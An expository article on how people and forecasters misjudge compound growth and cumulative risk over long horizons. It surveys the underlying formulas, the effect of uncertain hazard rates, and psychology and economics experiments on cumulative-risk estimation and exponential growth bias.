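# How forecasters judge compounding AI progress and cumulative risk over long horizons

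## What does it take to judge compounding growth and cumulative risk correctly?

Long-range forecasting means making explicit, checkable statements about events years or decades away, such as how large an economy will be in 2050, whether another country will declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years, or when machines will be able to do most paid work. These forecasts often require two judgements. The first is how large a quantity will be after many years if it grows by some percentage every year. The second is how likely an event is to happen at least once over many years if it has a small chance of happening each year. A forecaster of artificial intelligence (AI) needs the first to say how capable systems will be in ten years, and the second to say how probable an AI catastrophe is before 2100.

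Compound growth and cumulative risk can both be calculated exactly when the rate is known and steady, but few people can do the calculations in their heads. Growth accelerates, while cumulative risk levels off as it nears certainty, so a rule of thumb that underestimates one can overestimate the other.

### Growth at a steady percentage

A quantity that starts at X₀ and grows by a fraction g each period reaches X₀ × (1 + g)^T after T periods. Each period's growth applies to everything added earlier, so the increases keep getting larger. At 10% a year, the quantity is 2.6 times its starting size after 10 years, 6.7 times after 20 and 117 times after 50. Adding 10% of the original amount every year instead gives 2, 3 and 6 times, which is tolerably close at 10 years but far too low at 50. Psychologists call the tendency to guess in this straight-line way exponential growth bias, and they have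 run many experiments on it.

Compounding growth is easier to calculate using the doubling time, which is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. For an annual growth rate g, the doubling time is log 2 divided by log(1 + g), or about 35 years at 2%, 7.3 years at 10% and 3.8 years at 20%. A forecaster can then count doublings. At 10% a year, for example, a quantity doubles nearly seven times in 50 years. Shortening the doubling time from four years to two raises the growth over 20 years from 32-fold to 1,024-fold.

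### Risk over many periods

For risk, the counterpart of the growth rate is the hazard rate: the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative probability is the chance that the event happens at least once within a stated period. To get from the hazard rate to the cumulative probability, it is easiest to start with the chance of escaping. As McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Understanding cumulative risk*, explain, the chance of at least one bad outcome is 1 minus the chance of none. If each period carries the same chance f, and what happens in one period has no effect on the next, the chance of none in T periods is (1 − f)^T. The cumulative probability is then

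P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

which actuaries know as the compounding formula.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, consider a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year and treats the years as independent. The chance of at least one nuclear war in 100 years is then 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. They compare this answer with two shortcuts, adding the yearly chances, which gives 100%, and averaging them, which gives 1%, the same as for a single year.

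Adding up the chances of harm on each occasion overstates the chance of being harmed at least once. McCloy and colleagues imagine a drug that does harm on one occasion in three, taken three times. Adding the chances gives 3 × 1/3, or 100%, but the correct answer is 19/27, about 70%. The sum is too high because it counts a patient harmed twice as two patients. It equals the average number of harmful outcomes per patient, which is one. Since some patients are harmed two or three times, others must not be harmed at all. The same holds for any one-in-n chance repeated n times. A player who throws a die six times has a 66.5% chance of getting at least one six, and as n grows, the chance of at least one occurrence approaches 63.2%.

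Adding up yearly risks gives a fair approximation of the cumulative risk as long as the total stays small. McCloy and colleagues compare two drugs with side-effect risks of 1% and 3% a year. Over ten years the risks are 10% and 26%, while addition gives 10% and 30%. The error grows with the length of the period, and adding a 1% yearly risk over 200 years gives an impossible 200%.

The straight-line thinking that makes people underestimate compounding growth would make them overestimate cumulative risk. If people also underestimate long-run risk, they must be using some other mental process, closer to averaging than to adding.

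Tetlock and colleagues propose an explanation for temporal scope insensitivity, the tendency to give nearly the same probability for a short period and a much longer one. People asked for a probability may instead judge how prone the event is to happen, which comes more naturally. For example, they look at a regime's capabilities and intentions and judge it aggressive. This judgement of propensity has no upper limit, so the forecaster has to invent a way to convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. It also does not change with the period in question, because a regime that is aggressive over five years is just as aggressive over 25. The number the forecaster chose for the first period then acts as an anchor for the later ones.

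McCloy and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways of reasoning. Extensional reasoning lists the separate ways an event could happen and adds up their probabilities. Nonextensional reasoning relies on some index of likelihood, such as how typical a case seems of its category, and such an index has no unit of time.

The intuitive judgement still has some value, because a sense of how prone an event is to happen resembles a hazard rate. Both describe the strength of a tendency, and neither has to depend on how far ahead one looks. People go wrong when they report this sense of proneness as the probability for the whole period.

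### When the rate itself is uncertain

The 63.4% answer assumes the rate is known to be 1%. A forecaster who says "about 1% a year" often means that the rate is unknown and 1% is the middle of the range, which changes the right answer.

Suppose that the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, because an unnoticed safeguard may rule the event out. The average hazard is still 1%, as before. The 100-year probability is 0 if the hazard is 0 and 86.7% if it is 2%, so the forecaster's overall probability is the average of the two, 43%. The table compares this case with a hazard known to be 1% and with the sum of the yearly chances.

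| Period | Yearly chances summed | Hazard known to be 1% | Hazard equally likely to be 0 or 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 years | 10% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 25 years | 25% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| 50 years | 50% | 39.5% | 31.8% |
| 100 years | 100% | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 200 years | 200% | 86.6% | 49.1% |

The uncertainty hardly changes the answer over ten years, but it nearly halves it over 200, and the last column can never pass 50%. This is because each year without the event is evidence that the hazard is zero. After a century without the event, the probability that the hazard was zero all along has risen from 50% to 88%, and the chance of the event in the following year has dropped from 1% to 0.23%, even if the world has become no safer.

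Demographers worked out the mathematics long ago for populations rather than forecasts. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) builds life tables for populations whose members differ in their natural capacity for long life. It shows that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors are increasingly robust, and the population's death rate rises more slowly than any one person's risk.

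Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example closer to the forecaster's problem. The rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release. This could happen even if no former prisoner became less likely to reoffend, provided there were two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant hazard. In their illustration, 80% of the people have a hazard of 0.06 a year and the rest have a hazard of 0.01. The overall hazard falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.014 by year 75 because most of the high-risk group has left the pool.

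The same algebra applies when a forecaster replaces the groups with rival hypotheses about the rate, each with its own probability. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, set out two relationships. First, the survival curve of the whole is the weighted average of the survival curves of its parts, so a forecaster should average survival chances, not hazard rates. Second, the overall hazard's rate of change equals the average rate of change of the individual hazards minus the variance of those hazards. When every individual hazard is constant, only the variance term is left, so the overall hazard must fall, and it falls faster the more the hypotheses disagree.

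Economists reached the same result through interest rates. A discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives in some future year, shrinks over time exactly as a survival chance does. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that under uncertainty one should average the discount factors and not the rates. The effective rate then declines over time towards the lowest rate that anyone thinks possible. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, examined why people in experiments discount delayed rewards as if the hazard fell with delay. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains how uncertainty about the hazard can account for this. If a person weights each possible hazard by its probability, a suitable spread of hazards makes the chance of survival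 fall as 1/(1 + kt), much more slowly in the long run than compounding at a known rate. With an average hazard k of 1% a year, the 100-year risk is 50%. People who seem to be failing to compound may therefore be responding reasonably to not knowing the rate.

Uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected size of a compounding quantity. If growth is equally likely to be 0 or 20% a year, a quantity after 20 years is either unchanged or 38.3 times as large. The average of the two multiples is 19.7, whereas growth at the average rate of 10% would give only 6.7. Freeman (2010), in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, notes the same effect in finance, where the expected future value of an investment rises with uncertainty about interest rates. As the horizon lengthens, high-growth cases increasingly dominate the average, just as low-hazard cases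 increasingly dominate the chance of survival.

The expected multiple doesn't describe any single future well. In the example, growth by a factor of 19.7 is not one of the possible outcomes. A question may also call for the median, which the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If the possible growth rates are 0, 10% and 20%, each equally likely, the median multiple after 20 years is 6.7 and the expected multiple is 15.4. Two forecasters with the same beliefs can give either number, depending on how they read the question, which complicates scoring growth forecasts.

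It is therefore hard to show that forecasters are biased just because their probabilities rise little over longer horizons. If a forecaster gives 1% for the first year and believes that the hazard is constant but unknown, any 100-year probability from 1% to 63.4% is consistent with some set of beliefs. An answer of 1% requires the strange belief that the event has a 1% chance of being certain to happen within the year and a 99% chance of being impossible, but answers in the middle of the range don't require unusual beliefs. If the hazard can change over time, an even wider range of answers is possible. Someone who thinks that a danger will be concentrated in a few critical years should give nearly the same probability for the end of those years as for a century later.

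A better test is to work out what the series implies for each period. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of the event in the next 10 years and 12% in the next 20. If the event doesn't happen in the first decade, the implied chance that it happens in the second is (0.12 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 2.2%. A researcher can ask the forecaster why the risk should drop from 10% to 2.2%. If the forecaster can explain the drop, the series may be sound. If the forecaster separately puts that chance at 10%, the two sets of answers contradict each other.

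### Coherence and accuracy

Such a contradiction is a failure of coherence. A person's forecasts are coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, and accurate if they match what happened. Tetlock and colleagues test the two separately. A forecaster can compound correctly from a wrong starting figure and so be coherent but inaccurate. For example, Tetlock and colleagues correctly combine a hundred yearly chances of 1% into 63.4%, but they do not assume that the 1% is correct.

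An incoherent forecast can be more accurate than a coherent one when its errors cancel. Tetlock and colleagues describe a forecaster who starts too high and then barely moves, giving 50% for five years, 60% for ten and 60% for 25. If the true chance in each five-year period is 17%, the true 25-year probability is 61%, close to the forecaster's 60%. A forecaster who also started at 50% but compounded correctly would have said 97%. Errors can also cancel in the opposite direction. Suppose the true five-year chance is 40%, which makes the 25-year probability 92%. A forecaster who starts too low, at 20%, and then jumps to 40% and 100% will be closer at 25 years than one who compounds from 20% and reaches 67%.

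A good score at a long horizon does not prove that a forecaster reasons soundly about time, and teaching people the compounding formula won't necessarily improve their forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues expect it to help if the underlying risk stays steady and the forecasts for the first period are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If the first-period forecasts are too high, teaching the formula could make later ones worse.

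A researcher can test whether forecasts are coherent on the day of the survey, but has to wait for events to test whether they are accurate. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected from experts in 1997 could not be fully scored until 2022. Tetlock and colleagues also asked whether nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 100 years, and the final score on that question is due in 2097.

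## Do people underestimate how risk adds up over repeated exposures?

A long-range probability can be too low because the forecaster compounded the yearly risk badly or because their estimate of the yearly risk was too low. Psychologists test compounding alone by giving people the yearly risk. For example, they say that a contraceptive fails for 10% of its users each year and ask for the chance of pregnancy within three years. If the years are independent, the compounding formula gives a single right answer.

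Ela (2017), in a conference paper on contraception, notes that young adults tend to overestimate the chance of pregnancy from one act of unprotected sex but underestimate it over many. Since they start with too high a figure and still reach too low a total, this suggests that they combine the risks incorrectly.

The experiments ask people to estimate either the chance of avoiding harm across all exposures or the chance of being harmed at least once, and these two questions differ in how hard people find them.

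### Early studies of repeated risk

According to Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, Bar-Hillel (1973) found in *On the subjective probability of compound events* that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Consider a machine with ten independent parts, each with a 5% chance of failing this year. The chance that all ten keep working is 60%, and the chance that at least one fails is 40%. Someone who made both errors would put the first chance somewhere between 60% and 95% and the second between 5% and 40%.

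Anchoring and adjustment, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, can explain both errors. People start from a number they already have, here the figure for a single part, and adjust it too little.

Fischhoff (1985) found a more basic error in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, where he asked respondents for the probability that three independent events would all occur. That probability cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the respondents consistently kept to that limit. As a group, they greatly overestimated the probability that all three events would occur. People who make the same mistake about repeated exposures will overestimate their chance of avoiding harm every time, and so underestimate their risk.

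Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, argued that motorists who think about one trip at a time are unlikely to wear a seat belt, because the chance of death or injury on any one trip may be too small to worry them. In this argument, motorists overlook the cumulative risk rather than miscalculate it. Thinking about a lifetime of driving might raise the perceived risk and persuade more of them to wear a seat belt. If the chance of serious injury were one in a million per trip, for example, a motorist who made 40,000 trips would face a total risk of 3.9%.

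Contraception is a natural test because couples rely on a method for years. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990), in *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, asked people to estimate the chance of avoiding pregnancy with different contraceptives. McCloy and colleagues report that only half of participants realised that this chance falls steadily over time. The rest thought it would stay the same, rise, or go up and down. Many of those who expected a fall underestimated how fast it would happen. Participants also failed to notice that a small difference in short-term risk can become a large one over time.

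### The wrong methods people use

In *Judging cumulative risk*, Doyle (1997) studied more closely how people reach their answers. He ran four studies, which McCloy and colleagues describe. In one scenario, a house had a 0.5% chance of being hit by a natural hazard in any year, which Doyle also described as damage to 5 homes in every 1,000. Participants estimated the chance of avoiding the hazard, or of being hit at least once, over periods from one month to 50 years. Other scenarios concerned contraceptives, over periods of up to 25 years. Doyle also varied the yearly risk.

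Many participants got the direction of change wrong. When asked about the chance of escaping harm, 50% in the contraceptive scenarios and 25% in the natural-hazard scenarios failed to see that it must keep falling over longer periods. Most of these people either repeated the one-year figure for every period or thought the chance would rise. When asked about the chance of suffering harm at least once, 28% and 16%, respectively, failed to see that it must keep rising. The arithmetic is the same in all four cases, so both the subject and the form of the question affect how well people do.

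Most participants calculated their answers using the wrong method, and few guessed. On the at-least-once questions, participants most often multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years. This took some of them past 100%, while others dropped the method when they reached that point. On the questions about escaping harm, they commonly subtracted that product from 100%, or started with the one-year figure and subtracted a fixed amount each time. Only two participants used the correct method on these questions, and nobody did on the at-least-once questions.

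Doyle's participants erred in both directions. A yearly risk of 0.5% compounds to 22% over 50 years. Multiplying the yearly risk by 50 gives 25%, which is slightly too high, and repeating the one-year figure gives 0.5%, which is far too low. Later papers often cite Doyle only for underestimation. For example, *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) lists his study among the evidence that people underestimate the effect of repeated exposure, although the most common method on his at-least-once questions overestimates it.

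McCloy and colleagues introduce the problem with a drug that has a 5% risk of a harmful side effect each year and is taken for five years. The chance of escaping harm is 0.95^5, or 77% (they print 78%), so the chance of harm is 23%. They cite Doyle for a study in which only one or two people in every hundred solved such a problem correctly. Few people use the right method, then, but the result gives little information about the size of their errors, because it counts 25% (the yearly risk multiplied by five) as wrong along with 5% (the yearly risk repeated), even though 25% is close enough for most purposes.

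### Losing track of who is still at risk

McCloy and colleagues explain these errors with the theory of mental models. In this theory, people untrained in probability imagine the possible outcomes, treat them as equally likely unless told otherwise, and judge how likely an event is by the share of outcomes in which it occurs. People who reason this way should be able to solve a cumulative-risk problem one step at a time. Suppose 27 people take the drug from their earlier example, which harms one person in three on each occasion. After the first dose 18 are unharmed, after the second 12, and after the third 8. Each step is easy if one applies the risk only to the people who are still unharmed.

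To show how estimates of cumulative risk can go wrong, McCloy and colleagues wrote a computer program that repeatedly works out how many people suffer harm and subtracts that number to find how many remain unharmed. With 1,000 people and a 20% risk, the number unharmed goes from 800 to 640 to 512. If the program works out the number harmed only once and subtracts the same 200 each time, it gives 800, 600 and 400, which overstates the risk. If it always subtracts from the original 1,000, it gives 800 every time, which understates the risk.

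Their first experiment tested whether people do better when the question directs them to the people who have escaped harm so far. Thirty-seven people at Trinity College Dublin, most of them undergraduates, each solved three problems about a contraceptive, a toxic fruit and an eye infection, with risks of 10%, 20% and 30% per year or per portion. They started with a group of 1,000 people, worked through three periods, and then gave the number who had escaped throughout and the number harmed at least once. In the standard version, the question about the second year of the infection referred again to all 1,000 villagers, while in the "subset" version it referred only to those who had escaped in the first year. About half of the participants read the risks as percentages, and the others as frequencies, such as 30 out of every 100 people.

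The subset wording made participants much more accurate. Those who had it got an average of 22.0 out of 24 numbers right, compared with 15.4 for the others. They also correctly answered the final question, how many people would suffer harm at least once, on an average of 2.1 of the three problems, compared with 1.1 for the others.

Frequencies did not reliably help. Participants who read frequencies got 18.3 numbers right, and those who read percentages got 19.3. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had shown in 1995 that frequencies helped people with a different kind of problem, revising a probability after seeing a test result. The Dublin experiment was a weak test of whether frequencies also help with cumulative risk, because each of the four groups had only nine or ten members and all of them gave their answers as numbers of people, whichever format they had read. McCloy and colleagues also acknowledge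 that it is unclear what a natural frequency would be in a cumulative risk problem.

The participants' rough work showed the same errors as the computer program. They used the correct method on 65% of the problems, though sometimes with arithmetic mistakes. On 19% they subtracted a fixed number of people each time, and on 14% they kept the number unharmed the same. For the eye infection, the correct number unharmed after three years is 343 out of 1,000. Subtracting 300 each year leaves 100, and keeping the number the same after the first year leaves 700.

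In the second experiment, 58 students worked only on the fruit problem and said how many people would fall ill for the first time after each portion. The correct numbers are 200, 160 and 128, for a total of 488. In the subset group, 18 of 31 students got this total right, compared with 7 of 27 in the other group. (The paper's text makes clear that its table swaps the columns for right and wrong answers here.) Twelve of the 58 students added the same number of people for every portion, which gives 600, and four kept the number at 200. Methods that overestimate the risk were therefore three times as common as methods that underestimate it.

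These results show that people can do the calculation when someone else lays it out for them. Even the standard version broke the problem into steps with whole numbers, and McCloy and colleagues think this helps explain why all their groups did much better than participants in earlier studies. They did not test whether anyone could later solve a new problem without the prompts.

### Anchoring, averaging and adding

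People may make these errors because they lose track of who is still at risk, anchor on the figure for a single period, average the risks, or add them. Most experiments on repeated risk cannot separate anchoring from averaging. If the risk is 5% every year, the average is also 5%, so someone who averages gives the same answer as someone who starts at 5% and does not adjust.

The word "anchoring" is confusing here because it has two meanings. McCloy and colleagues, following Doyle, use "anchoring and subtraction" to mean subtracting a fixed amount each time. If that amount is the whole of the first year's harm, the method is the same as adding up the yearly risks, and it overestimates the total. Tversky and Kahneman use "anchoring" to mean starting from an initial value and adjusting too little, which here underestimates the total.

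Researchers need risks that differ from one another to tell the explanations apart. Suppose a production line has four steps, three with no risk and one with a 10% chance of an error. The chance of an error in the finished product is 10%, which is also the sum of the four risks. Someone who anchors on the 10% and adjusts upwards will say 10% or more. Only someone who averages the four risks, which gives 2.5%, or who anchors on one of the zeros will say less.

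Juslin and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with students at Uppsala University. In the first, half of the 40 participants judged the risk of an error in a whisky production line with four steps. The other half judged the concentration of a substance in the blood from the levels of four virus strains. Both tasks used the same numbers and had the same correct formula, but the blood task did not involve chance. Some participants combined the chances or proportions of a fault, and others combined those of no fault. Each participant made 36 judgements without feedback, then 60 in which they were told the right answer each time, and then another set without feedback.

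Before training, most participants underestimated the chance of at least one error and overestimated the chance of none, as people would if they were averaging. After training, the typical error fell from 23 percentage points to 9. Participants also gave accurate answers for totals outside the range they had practised on, so they had learned more than a set of examples. But few had learned to multiply. Those who judged the chance of at least one error still tended to overshoot when the total was high, which suggests that they were adding. Some seemed to add the risks and report a proportion of the sum, such as 80%, while others added but never gave an answer above about 70%. Some participants appeared to multiply, but only when they judged the chance of no error in the production line.

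The second experiment, with another 40 students, included problems in which only one step carried any risk, so the correct answer was already on the screen. Before training, students who judged the chance of at least one error still underestimated it on average in these problems. Averaging explains this better than anchoring on the stated risk. However, the match between individual students' errors and the pattern expected from averaging was not statistically reliable.

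Juslin and colleagues fitted a model that covers both averaging and adding, in which a person adds up the risks and multiplies the sum by a weight. With four risks, a weight of 1 means adding and a weight of 0.25 means averaging. Among participants who judged the chance of at least one production error in the first experiment, the median weight was 0.58 before training and 0.83 afterwards. In the second experiment, it was already 0.82 before training. People may therefore use one additive method, with a weight that varies with the person, the problem and the amount of practice. They underestimate the risk when the weight is low and can overestimate it when the weight is high.

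Juslin and colleagues think people understand roughly how risks combine but struggle to multiply in their heads. When people add, each new risk raises the total by its full amount. To combine risks correctly, they must adjust the effect of each one for all those that came before, which puts a heavy load on working memory. Experience gives people little reason to stop adding, because the answer is nearly right when the total is small.

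The third experiment tested this explanation by removing the need to multiply. Of 36 students, a third saw each risk as a score equal to −100 × log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of an error. A 50% risk scores 100, and two such risks score 200, which corresponds to the correct total risk of 75%. These students only had to add the scores, and after 30 practice problems their answers were almost perfect. Students who saw the risks as coloured bars did no better than those who saw ordinary probabilities. When the hazard rate is constant, the total score rises linearly with time, so someone who extrapolates it linearly will get the right answer.

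Another explanation is that people underestimate cumulative risk because they want it to be low. In *Motivation Influences the Underestimation of Cumulative Risk*, Knäuper, Kornik and colleagues (2005) argue that earlier researchers put too much weight on mental shortcuts such as anchoring when explaining the error, and that motives matter too. People who judge their own chance of pregnancy or a flood may well prefer a low number. But the students in Uppsala had no obvious stake in a whisky production line and still underestimated its risks, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation.

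### Flood risk and the effect of stating the total

De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, studied people's estimates of long-run flood risk and their choices about insurance. The estimates fell into two clusters, one far too low and the other moderately too high. People who underestimated the risk also made riskier choices.

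De La Maza and colleagues did the calculation for people by telling them the cumulative probability over relevant periods, instead of only the annual probability. This inexpensive remedy improved both participants' judgements and the choices they made to protect themselves.

Chaudhry and colleagues asked whether such an effect would last. Homeowners usually decide every year whether to buy flood insurance, after seeing whether a flood has happened. Earlier research suggested that people who make repeated decisions with feedback start to ignore the probabilities they were told and rely on their own experience. After several years without a flood, a homeowner might stop paying attention to a warning about flood risk over the next 30 years.

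In six experiments with real incentives, Chaudhry and colleagues compared how people respond to short-period and cumulative probabilities. A 1% annual chance of a flood, for example, amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years, the length of a typical mortgage. Participants chose between a certain small loss, such as the price of insurance, and the risk of a much larger one. Stating the cumulative probability led more of them to protect themselves, and the size of the effect did not change when they decided repeatedly and saw the results.

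It is less clear how well people understood the cumulative figure. Chaudhry and colleagues found that people responded strongly to the size of the probability, but less strongly when it covered a longer period. Some discounting is right, since a 26% chance over 200 years is a yearly risk of only about 0.15%. People could also buy more insurance just because 26% looks alarming next to 1%, without learning anything about how risks combine.

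### When the error is too low and when it is too high

People underestimate cumulative risk when they give one period's risk as the total, average the risks, or adjust too little from the first number they see. They overestimate it when they add the risks or multiply one period's risk by the number of periods. The table shows the errors from two of these methods for a yearly risk of 5%, with sums capped at 100%. The last column gives the average answer when half of a group uses each method.

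| Period | Correct answer | Repeating the yearly figure | Adding, up to 100% | Average of an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22.6% | 5% | 25% | 15.0% |
| 10 years | 40.1% | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 20 years | 64.2% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 50 years | 92.3% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |

The two errors differ greatly in size. Adding the yearly risks is nearly right over five years and least accurate at 20 years, when the sum reaches 100%. After that the error shrinks, because the correct answer also approaches 100%. The error from repeating the yearly figure keeps growing, reaching 87 percentage points after 50 years. If the participants in De La Maza and colleagues' study used these two methods, that would explain why one group was far too low and the other only moderately too high.

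The difference also makes a group's average misleading. In the equal mix, the average is too low for every period in the table, although half of the group overestimates the risk. A researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that people underestimate cumulative risk and might advise everyone to raise their estimates, which would make half of the answers worse. With other proportions, the errors can cancel. If 22 people in 100 repeated the yearly figure and the other 78 added, their average for ten years would be the correct 40.1%, although every individual answer would be off by more than nine points.

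## Do people underestimate compounding growth?

Adding up yearly percentages overstates cumulative risk, but it understates growth. Psychologists and economists have studied people's tendency to underestimate growth, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s, mostly by giving people a series of numbers to continue or a growth rate to apply. Most participants underestimate growth in both kinds of task, but the size of the error varies greatly.

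### Continuing a series of numbers

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people five yearly figures and asked them to predict a later one by intuition. A typical series is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the figure five years later should be 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

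When growth is this fast, a fairly small misjudgement of the rate is enough to halve the answer. Someone who thinks the figure grows 2.37-fold a year, instead of 2.72-fold, will get half the correct value. To get a tenth of it, they have to think the figure grows only 1.7-fold a year, which is a serious error.

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) restates the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to the answers. If a series grows by a factor of e^b each year, where e is about 2.718, people continue it as if the factor were αe^(βb). β is the share of the exponent they take into account, and α is a general willingness to give large numbers, whatever the growth rate. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. In the series above, b is 1, so a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 would treat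 growth of 172% a year as growth of 22% and predict about 400. That is lower than even a straight line through the last two figures, which would give 613 after five more yearly increases of 93.

Seeing more of the series did not improve people's forecasts in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978), which tested 128 psychology students in Leiden. Some students saw three figures, such as 3, 20 and 148, while others saw the same growth in five or seven steps. They had 20 seconds for each problem and were to assume that the process would continue unchecked.

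Showing students more figures made their predictions worse. For the series ending in 148, the correct answer was about 8,100. The curves that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' answers give about 780 when three figures were shown, 440 for five and 320 for seven. This counts against Jones's rival theory that people fit the simplest polynomial (a curve built from powers such as squares and cubes) to the figures they see. If they did, more figures would require higher powers, and predictions would rise.

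The students who saw three figures were no more sensitive to the growth rate than the others, since β was close to zero in every group. In effect, students multiplied the last figure by roughly the same number however fast the series grew. They multiplied it by about 7.6 when they saw three figures, 2.2 when they saw five and 1.9 when they saw seven, while the correct multiple ranged from 55 to 600. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that big jumps between figures give people a general feeling that the answer will be large.

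People judge shrinking series much more accurately than growing ones. Timmers and Wagenaar note that you can describe population growth as a fall in land per person, or rising prices as a fall in how much petrol a dollar buys. They gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series of numbers, and about a quarter of the students answered correctly. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65. In a falling series, the figures shown already cover most of the change, and the answer must lie between zero and the last figure. In a second experiment, 27 students compared rising and falling curves and said which would reach the edge of the graph first. The two always reached it together, but 67% of the answers favoured the type with a negative exponent, which bends most sharply early on.

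### Two formulas for the bias

Economists usually tell people the growth rate, which removes the need to work it out from a series. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, brought the bias into economics with a model that shrinks the exponent. Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2017), in *Individual Preferences and the Exponential Growth Bias*, write it as follows. A quantity that grows at rate i for τ periods really grows by a factor of (1 + i)^τ, but a biased person perceives

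(1 + i)^((1 − θ)τ)

When θ is 0, a person perceives growth correctly, and when θ is 1, they see no growth at all. At 0.5, they see 20 years of growth as if it were 10. This model is the same as Wagenaar and Sagaria's with α at 1 and β equal to 1 − θ.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, mix compound and simple growth instead. They also use the letter α, but for something else: how accurately a person perceives compounding. For a steady rate i over T periods, the perceived multiple is

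(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

This gives the correct answer when α is 1 and a straight line when α is 0. The table applies both formulas to growth of 10% a year, with the bias at half strength.

| Years | Correct multiple | Straight line | Stango and Zinman, θ = 0.5 | Levy and Tasoff, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
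| 50 | 117 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 14.0 |

"Half strength" therefore means different things in the two models. At 20 years, Stango and Zinman's formula gives a lower answer than a straight line would, and its answers stay lower until about year 28. The formula also predicts that a biased person will be wrong in the first year, before anything has compounded. Levy and Tasoff objected to Wagenaar and Sagaria's version on these grounds, because about three-quarters of the participants in Levy and Tasoff's own study got a one-period question exactly right.

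In Levy and Tasoff's model, the error also depends on the unit of time. A person who assumes linear growth and is told "10% a year" will expect a multiple of 3.0 after 20 years. If the same growth is described as 159% a decade, that person will expect a multiple of 4.2, because there are only two periods to add. The error is largest when the periods are very short. A debt that grows by 1% a day multiplies 38-fold in a year, but adding the daily interest gives only 4.7-fold.

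Königsheim and colleagues report that Stango and Zinman estimated a median θ of 0.2, which would reduce the 20-year multiple of 6.7 to 4.6. The β of 0.20 in the early experiments corresponds to a θ of 0.8, which would reduce it to 1.5. People continuing a steep series of numbers were evidently far more biased than people answering questions about loans, so researchers can't use a θ estimated from one task to correct forecasts in another.

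### How the bias varies between people

Levy and Tasoff measured the bias in a nationally representative panel of American households. Of 990 people invited, 569 took part. In one question, participants had to say what fixed sum would equal the value of $100 after it grew by 10% a period for 20 periods. They earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer, had a week to finish, and could use any calculator or ask anyone for help.

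A third of the participants had an α of zero, meaning that they treated compound growth as a straight line, and only 4% were completely correct. The median α was 0.53 (the paper's introduction gives 0.6). On questions where the bias should lower the answer, the median participant was about 40% too low on average. In the control group, 62% of those who started with an α of zero had one again on a second set of questions, so the tendency to treat growth as linear is fairly stable, though many people don't do it every time.

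Neither general education nor age made a difference in this sample. Specialised knowledge may help more. Econlib (2009) quotes a study in the *Journal of Economic Psychology* that asked people to estimate the total effect of annual economic growth above 1%. The correct answer was 238.64%. About 90% of participants guessed too low, but experts underestimated less than others. The post cites this as evidence that non-economists are pessimistic about the economy. But the question had an exact answer, so people could have underestimated it because of bad arithmetic rather than pessimism.

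Estimates of the bias are less certain when researchers infer it from choices about money. Königsheim and colleagues asked people to choose between a payment in one month and a larger payment in seven months, giving either the full amount of the larger payment or only the monthly interest rate. About 46% of participants demanded a higher rate when they had to do the compounding themselves, as the bias predicts. But the estimated bias fell by half when the researchers accounted for the possibility that an extra euro may matter less to someone who already has more.

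### Saving, borrowing and overconfidence

If people underestimate compound interest, they will underestimate both what debt costs and what saving earns. Stango and Zinman found that households with more of this bias borrow more, save less and prefer shorter loans, even after allowing for many other household characteristics. Their earlier paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, reported that when a loan's repayments imply an interest rate of 50%, the typical consumer underestimates the rate by about 30 percentage points. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, McKenzie and Liersch (2011) found that most participants in an experiment expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

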